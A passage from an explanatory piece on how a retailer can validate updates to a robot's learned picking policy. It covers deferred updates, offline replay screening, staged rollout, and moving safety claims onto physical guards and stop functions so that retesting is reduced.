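The retailer could install fewer updates. A contract can give it the right to keep a tested version for a year and receive security patches separately. But a fix for a known danger would also have to wait, so the retailer would need to restrict the robot's work in the meantime.

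Another is to screen each update quickly before deciding whether to test it fully. The new version can compute movements from recorded camera images without controlling the arms, and staff can look at the cases where it differs most from the old version. This could cover thousands of picks overnight. It compares only the first chunk of movement from each recorded moment, because a different movement would have changed what the cameras saw next. A short bench trial comparing the two versions can then show whether the new one is clearly worse. Staff can use these checks to reject a bad update within days, but the checks don't make the old version's 3,000 clean trials count as evidence for the new one.

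The retailer can also introduce an update in stages. It estimated that 300 clean picks were enough for the ordinary goods. The robot can make that many in well under a day, but the retailer should still spread them over several days. The new version could start with sponges and similar products while the scissors trials continue.

The most effective way to reduce retesting after a model update is to make fewer safety claims depend on the policy. For example, an update doesn't call for new tests of a rigid box that holds the scissors, or of a safety function that stops both arms when a hand is in the hand-over area.

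The objection is therefore correct about claims that a learned policy by itself prevents a rare and severe injury. No user can make such a claim and also accept monthly updates. A retailer whose supplier insists on automatic updates should change the goods, the bench or the safety functions before the robot enters service, so that its safety case no longer contains any such claim.
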